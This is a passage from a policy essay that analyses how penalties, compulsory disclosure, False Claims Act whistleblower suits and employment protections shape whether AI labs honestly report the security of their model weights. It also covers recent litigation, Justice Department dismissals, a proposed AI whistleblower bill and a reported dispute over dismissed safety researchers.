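| Claim falsely that they are secure | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Stay silent, or admit weakness if disclosure is compulsory | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A $1 billion penalty doesn't stop the lab from lying about its security. A $15 billion penalty does, but the lab then stays silent instead of securing the weights. Raising the penalty further wouldn't change this, because silence costs the lab nothing and securing the weights would lose it $1 billion.

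Compulsory disclosure prevents a lab from staying silent, but it also makes lying more tempting. A $15 billion penalty was enough to deter lying when the lab could say nothing, but it is not enough when the lab must otherwise pay for security or admit to having none. In this example, the lab secures its weights only once the penalty exceeds $20 billion. If admitting weakness cost it only $500 million, the same penalty would lead it to disclose its poor security honestly instead of fixing it. Customers and officials would benefit from knowing the truth, but a thief could still take the weights.

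Penalties on this scale are hard to imagine outside securities law. Anthropic's liability under Section 11 could reach $15 billion if a misstatement in its registration statement lowered its share price by about $13. SB 53 requires disclosure from large developers, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A 10 percent chance of paying that is an expected cost of $100,000, which is less than a lab could spend on one security engineer.

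Companies also have a fourth choice, puffery. Suppose general praise of its security would win Tarn half of the $6 million at no legal risk. Even with a $25 million penalty, Tarn would then make $3 million from puffery, $2 million from real security and $1 million from lying.

Large penalties can also discourage honest companies from speaking if courts sometimes punish innocent mistakes, as Section 11 allows. If a lab that had secured its weights faced a 2 percent chance of paying $25 billion over an error in its description, its expected cost would be $500 million. That would eliminate its advantage over a liar in the last column of the table.

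Some economic theory suggests that few sellers will stay silent about the quality of their products. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who can prove how good their products are but can't lie about them. The best seller discloses, so buyers assume that the silent ones are worse. The best of those then has a reason to disclose too, and so on, until only the worst stays silent. On this argument, a penalty high enough to stop lying would be enough to bring about disclosure without making it compulsory.

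But the argument depends on claims being easy to prove and buyers being suspicious of silence, and neither is reliably true in security. A lab has a legitimate reason to keep some defences secret, so its customers can't tell whether it is being cautious or hiding weaknesses. Buyers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people receiving information underestimated how bad undisclosed news was likely to be.

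In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik (2009) modeled people who can exaggerate but face larger penalties for bigger exaggerations. A sender knows a number, such as its own true score, and wants a reader to think it is higher. Senders exaggerate, but readers expect this and correct for it, so they can still work out the truth in the lower part of the scale. Near the top, senders run out of room to exaggerate, so those with good and very good scores bunch at the maximum and readers cannot tell them apart. When the penalties for lying are larger, senders exaggerate less and fewer of them bunch at the top.

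The maximum SPRS score is 110, and the three disputed scores were 98, 104 and 110. Three cases that came to light prove little about thousands of other contractors. Still, if Kartik's model is roughly right, an official should trust a reported 60 more than a reported 110, because few contractors would exaggerate and stop at 60. The model fits the FCA only loosely because the penalty does not rise smoothly with the size of the lie, though a gap of 246 points is easier to call material than a gap of six.

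The analysis so far treats a company as one person, but the manager who approves a false score may win a contract and a bonus this year, while shareholders or an insurer pay the penalty five years later. CMMC's requirement that a named official affirm the score moves some of the risk to the person who makes the choice, as did the SEC's decision to sue Timothy Brown.

### How many lies come to light

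The model depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured for false statements about security. The nearest evidence concerns corporate fraud in general. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2024) estimated how much of it goes undetected by studying the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed.

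The researchers compared how much fraud came to light at Andersen's former clients with how much came to light at similar companies that had used other auditors. Assuming that the extra scrutiny from new auditors exposed nearly all the fraud at the former clients, they estimated that about one-third of fraud normally comes to light. From that share, they estimated that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a range of 7 to 14 percent. If the new auditors missed some fraud, the share that normally comes to light is lower than one-third.

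The figure is probably even lower for security. Listed companies must have their accounts audited every year, and a company that invents profits may eventually run out of cash. But a company that falsely claims to have login controls may never face an outside security audit, and its finances may look normal. A break-in can, however, suddenly expose a lie about security, as happened in some of the early FCA settlements.

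A detected lie also leads to a penalty only if someone brings a case and wins it or forces a settlement. If a third of lies are detected and half of those lead to a payment (the half is a guess), *p* is about 17 percent. Tarn's penalty would then have to exceed $24 million to make security the better choice. Only the very largest cybersecurity settlements come close to that amount.

In the paper *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent, journalists and industry regulators about 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the SEC 7 percent. In healthcare, where the government is a major buyer and employees can file qui tam suits, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

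This suggests that rewards bring insiders forward, though healthcare differs from other industries in ways besides its whistleblower law. Consistent with an effect of rewards, whistleblowers began the cases behind 13 of the 20 cybersecurity settlements since 2021. The paper also shows why insiders might need a reward. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

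### Do whistleblowers' suits change behaviour?

Exposing one lie does not necessarily deter the next. Jetson Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, measured deterrence in Medicare by matching records of successful whistleblower suits with large samples of the bills that doctors and hospitals had submitted. For each kind of care in dispute, he compared spending with that on a weighted mix of other kinds of care that had followed the same trend before the suit. He estimated the deterrent effect from the gap that opened afterwards.

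He found that suits that brought in about $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion. Most of the saving came from curbing a single scheme, in which hospitals inflated their charges to collect extra payments meant for unusually expensive patients. Medicare also tightened its rules for those payments in 2003, so it is harder to know how much of the saving was due to whistleblowers. Because the suits he studied were successful, an average suit probably achieves less.

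The mechanism applies to security better than the number does. A hospital that reads about a competitor's settlement can stop submitting a type of bill the next day, and stopping saves it effort. To stop lying, a contractor that reads about MORSECORP's settlement has to either spend money on equipment, staff and written plans, or report a low score and risk losing work.

Leder-Luis could also see deterrence in Medicare's bills because spending fell, whereas a contractor's invoices look the same before and after it installs antivirus software. Nobody seems to have run the kind of study needed to measure deterrence in cybersecurity, such as one in which the government repeatedly assesses randomly chosen contractors to see whether the gap between their reported and true scores shrinks after a large settlement.

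The rewards are much smaller in cybersecurity, too. In the 12 settlements since 2021 for which the whistleblower's share was published, the median was about $850,000 before taxes and legal fees. That could compensate an engineer for a few years without work, but it may not tempt a researcher at an AI lab whose stock in the company is worth more.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

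Even these rewards depend on qui tam suits remaining lawful. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, who had accused several medical providers of misrepresenting their patients' conditions to Medicare and had continued alone after the government declined to intervene. The judge reasoned that relators exercise so much federal power that they are officers of the United States, whom the Constitution requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint. That argument had come closest to ending qui tam suits, but the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, rejected it on 1 September 2026.

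The appeals court vacated that decision on the narrow ground that a relator, unlike an officer, does not hold a continuing position, as Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit's Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open* (2026) explains. A relator's role lasts for only one case, and nobody else can take it over. Relators also lack an officer's continuing pay and receive a single award only if the case succeeds. The court did not decide whether relators exercise the kind of power that only officers may have.

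It also left two other arguments for the Florida judge to consider. One is that the president can't take care that the laws are faithfully executed without enough control over the relators who enforce them. The other is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so Congress can't give any of it to private citizens. The judge could therefore dismiss the case again on either ground.

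Two more appeals courts have similar cases before them. In Philadelphia, the drug company Janssen is challenging a $1.64 billion judgment, which arose from the largest jury verdict in the FCA's history. According to Morrison Foerster, the court appointed a mediator after hearing arguments in March, so the parties may settle before it rules. The other case is in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Two judges there have already written that the provisions may be unconstitutional. At the Supreme Court, Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett have shown interest in the question, and it takes four justices to accept a case.

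If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, the Justice Department could still sue contractors under the FCA, but insiders would have much less reason to bring it evidence. In October the department announced a programme that pays people whose information leads to criminal charges, but few security directors would risk a career for the money. Morrison Foerster's *FCA Enforcement Monthly* (2026) puts the payments at $10,000 to $30,000, and they are available only for healthcare offences and fraud on programmes run by eight federal agencies.

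### The Justice Department's power to dismiss

The Justice Department can also end a relator's case, and has begun doing so more often. Brenna Jenny said in January 2026 that the current administration had already used this power 25 times, compared with about six times a year under the previous one, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority* (2026). She said the most likely targets were suits without merit and suits that repeat what the public or the government already knows.

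The department went further on 18 September, when it revised its manual for prosecutors to say that it will evaluate every qui tam suit for possible dismissal, Sidley reports. Paul Perkins, a former official who oversaw the changes, said they encourage prosecutors to step in and dismiss even cases the department had earlier chosen to leave to the relator. Defendants can also ask the department to dismiss a case, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). Under such a policy, a company in Aerojet's position could have lobbied the department for years to end Markus's case.

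Courts are unlikely to stop the government from dismissing a whistleblower's suit. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran some of the trial sites for Pfizer's Covid vaccine. She reported what she saw as breaches of the trial's rules, lost her job, and sued in January 2021. The government first declined to intervene, but later intervened to have the case dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 13 November in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), explaining that a relator may bring the suit but the government still controls the claims.

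The court also upheld the dismissal of Jackson's retaliation claim. She had complained repeatedly to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration, but the trial judge found that she did not adequately plead that she had engaged in activity the FCA protects, or that Ventavia knew of it. An engineer who reports missing antivirus software purely as a technical problem could face the same difficulty, because the FCA protects efforts to stop fraud on the government, and a complaint about software may not mention the government.

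Senator Charles Grassley, who wrote the 1986 amendments that revived qui tam suits, objects to the new policy. In a letter to the department, Grassley (2026) argues that people will be less willing to risk their livelihoods if the government can end a strong case after years of work for reasons unrelated to its merits. He points out that an agency may oppose a suit because it is embarrassed that it missed the fraud. By his figures, whistleblowers' cases produced $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered under the FCA in fiscal 2025.

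The department also has a reasonable case, because a hopeless suit costs the defendant a great deal and forces agencies to search for documents and supply witnesses. The 25 dismissals are also few beside the 1,297 qui tam suits filed in fiscal 2025 alone. Cybersecurity suits do not seem to be a target for dismissal, since Jenny listed them among the department's priorities. She said their number had risen substantially and that most came from security and IT staff who alleged that their employers had ignored warnings or stored sensitive information improperly.

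The risk is probably greatest when the government badly needs the supplier. An official who depends on a lab's model has reason to oppose a suit that might disrupt its supply, and Jenny has named lack of agency support as one ground for dismissal. A relator could still sue under state law if a state had also paid. California has its own False Claims Act, and Morrison Foerster notes that Texas recovered nearly $80 million from drug companies on a theory that the Justice Department had rejected in federal court.

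More dismissals by the Department of Justice might help qui tam suits survive the constitutional challenge. One unresolved argument against the suits is that the president lacks control over relators, which is harder to defend if the department reviews every suit and ends those it dislikes. In a May memo about benefits fraud, the department stresses its "oversight and ultimate control" over cases it leaves to relators.

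### What protects an insider at an AI lab

Suppose a lab has published that 20 people can copy its newest weights, and an engineer there knows the number is 300. The engineer can sue as a relator under the False Claims Act only if the lab used the published figure to win federal money, and may receive an SEC award only if the figure misled investors. If the figure matters only to readers of a safety report, no federal law offers a reward.

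Protection against dismissal is uneven as well. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to their supervisors, so it now covers Anthropic's staff, but probably not OpenAI's while it is private. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to private companies too, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. It therefore does not protect an engineer who has told only a manager.

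In California, where most of the large labs are based, a general labour law protects employees who tell the authorities or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 also protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if it breaks no law. An engineer in another state might have neither protection.

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill some of these gaps. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a serious danger, or an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as a lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. In the engineer's case, giving 300 people access to the weights would fit that definition fairly well, even if the lab had not lied.

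Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not require workers to take such disputes to private arbitration, which is where Markus's claim over his dismissal ended up. But the bill offers whistleblowers no share of any penalty, so it would reduce the harm they face from retaliation without giving them a financial reason to report. It has supporters in both parties but does not appear to have passed either house by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

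### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported the dispute that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

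The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

A lab needs rules about sensitive information, partly because details of its defences would help someone trying to steal its weights. An employee who raises a sincere concern can still break a reasonable rule by doing so. But a company could also cite such a rule to get rid of critics, and outsiders can't tell which happened here without seeing the messages and the policies. No court has ruled on either account.

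Even if the researchers' account is right, the law might not help them much. METR is a private nonprofit, so SB 53 would not obviously protect messages to it, and the federal bill as introduced has a similar gap. Outside evaluators depend heavily on what a lab's staff show and tell them. If employees think that speaking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will learn less, whether or not OpenAI was justified in this case.

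### Intrusions that nobody has noticed

Even a well-protected whistleblower can report only what someone inside the company knows. An engineer usually knows whether logins require a second proof of identity, but not whether an intruder has copied the weights. Intruders went unnoticed for nearly two years in SolarWinds' network, by the SEC's account, and for about four years in Starwood's reservation system.

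Stolen weights may be even harder to notice, because the lab keeps its own copy and the thief has good reason to stay quiet. If a lab sincerely but wrongly states that nobody has stolen its weights, no insider can contradict it, and even under Section 11 nobody could sue until somebody discovers the theft. In the model, *p* is then close to zero, so raising *F* has very little effect.

Liability might even discourage a lab from checking its own security, since a check can produce evidence against it, as MORSECORP's audit did. A lab that keeps few logs can truthfully keep saying that it has found no evidence of theft.

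A lab's description of how it looks for intruders is easier to check. The lab could state which transfers of its weights it logs, how long it keeps the logs, and how often a hired team has tried to copy the weights without setting off an alarm. The engineers who run those systems would know if any of this was false.
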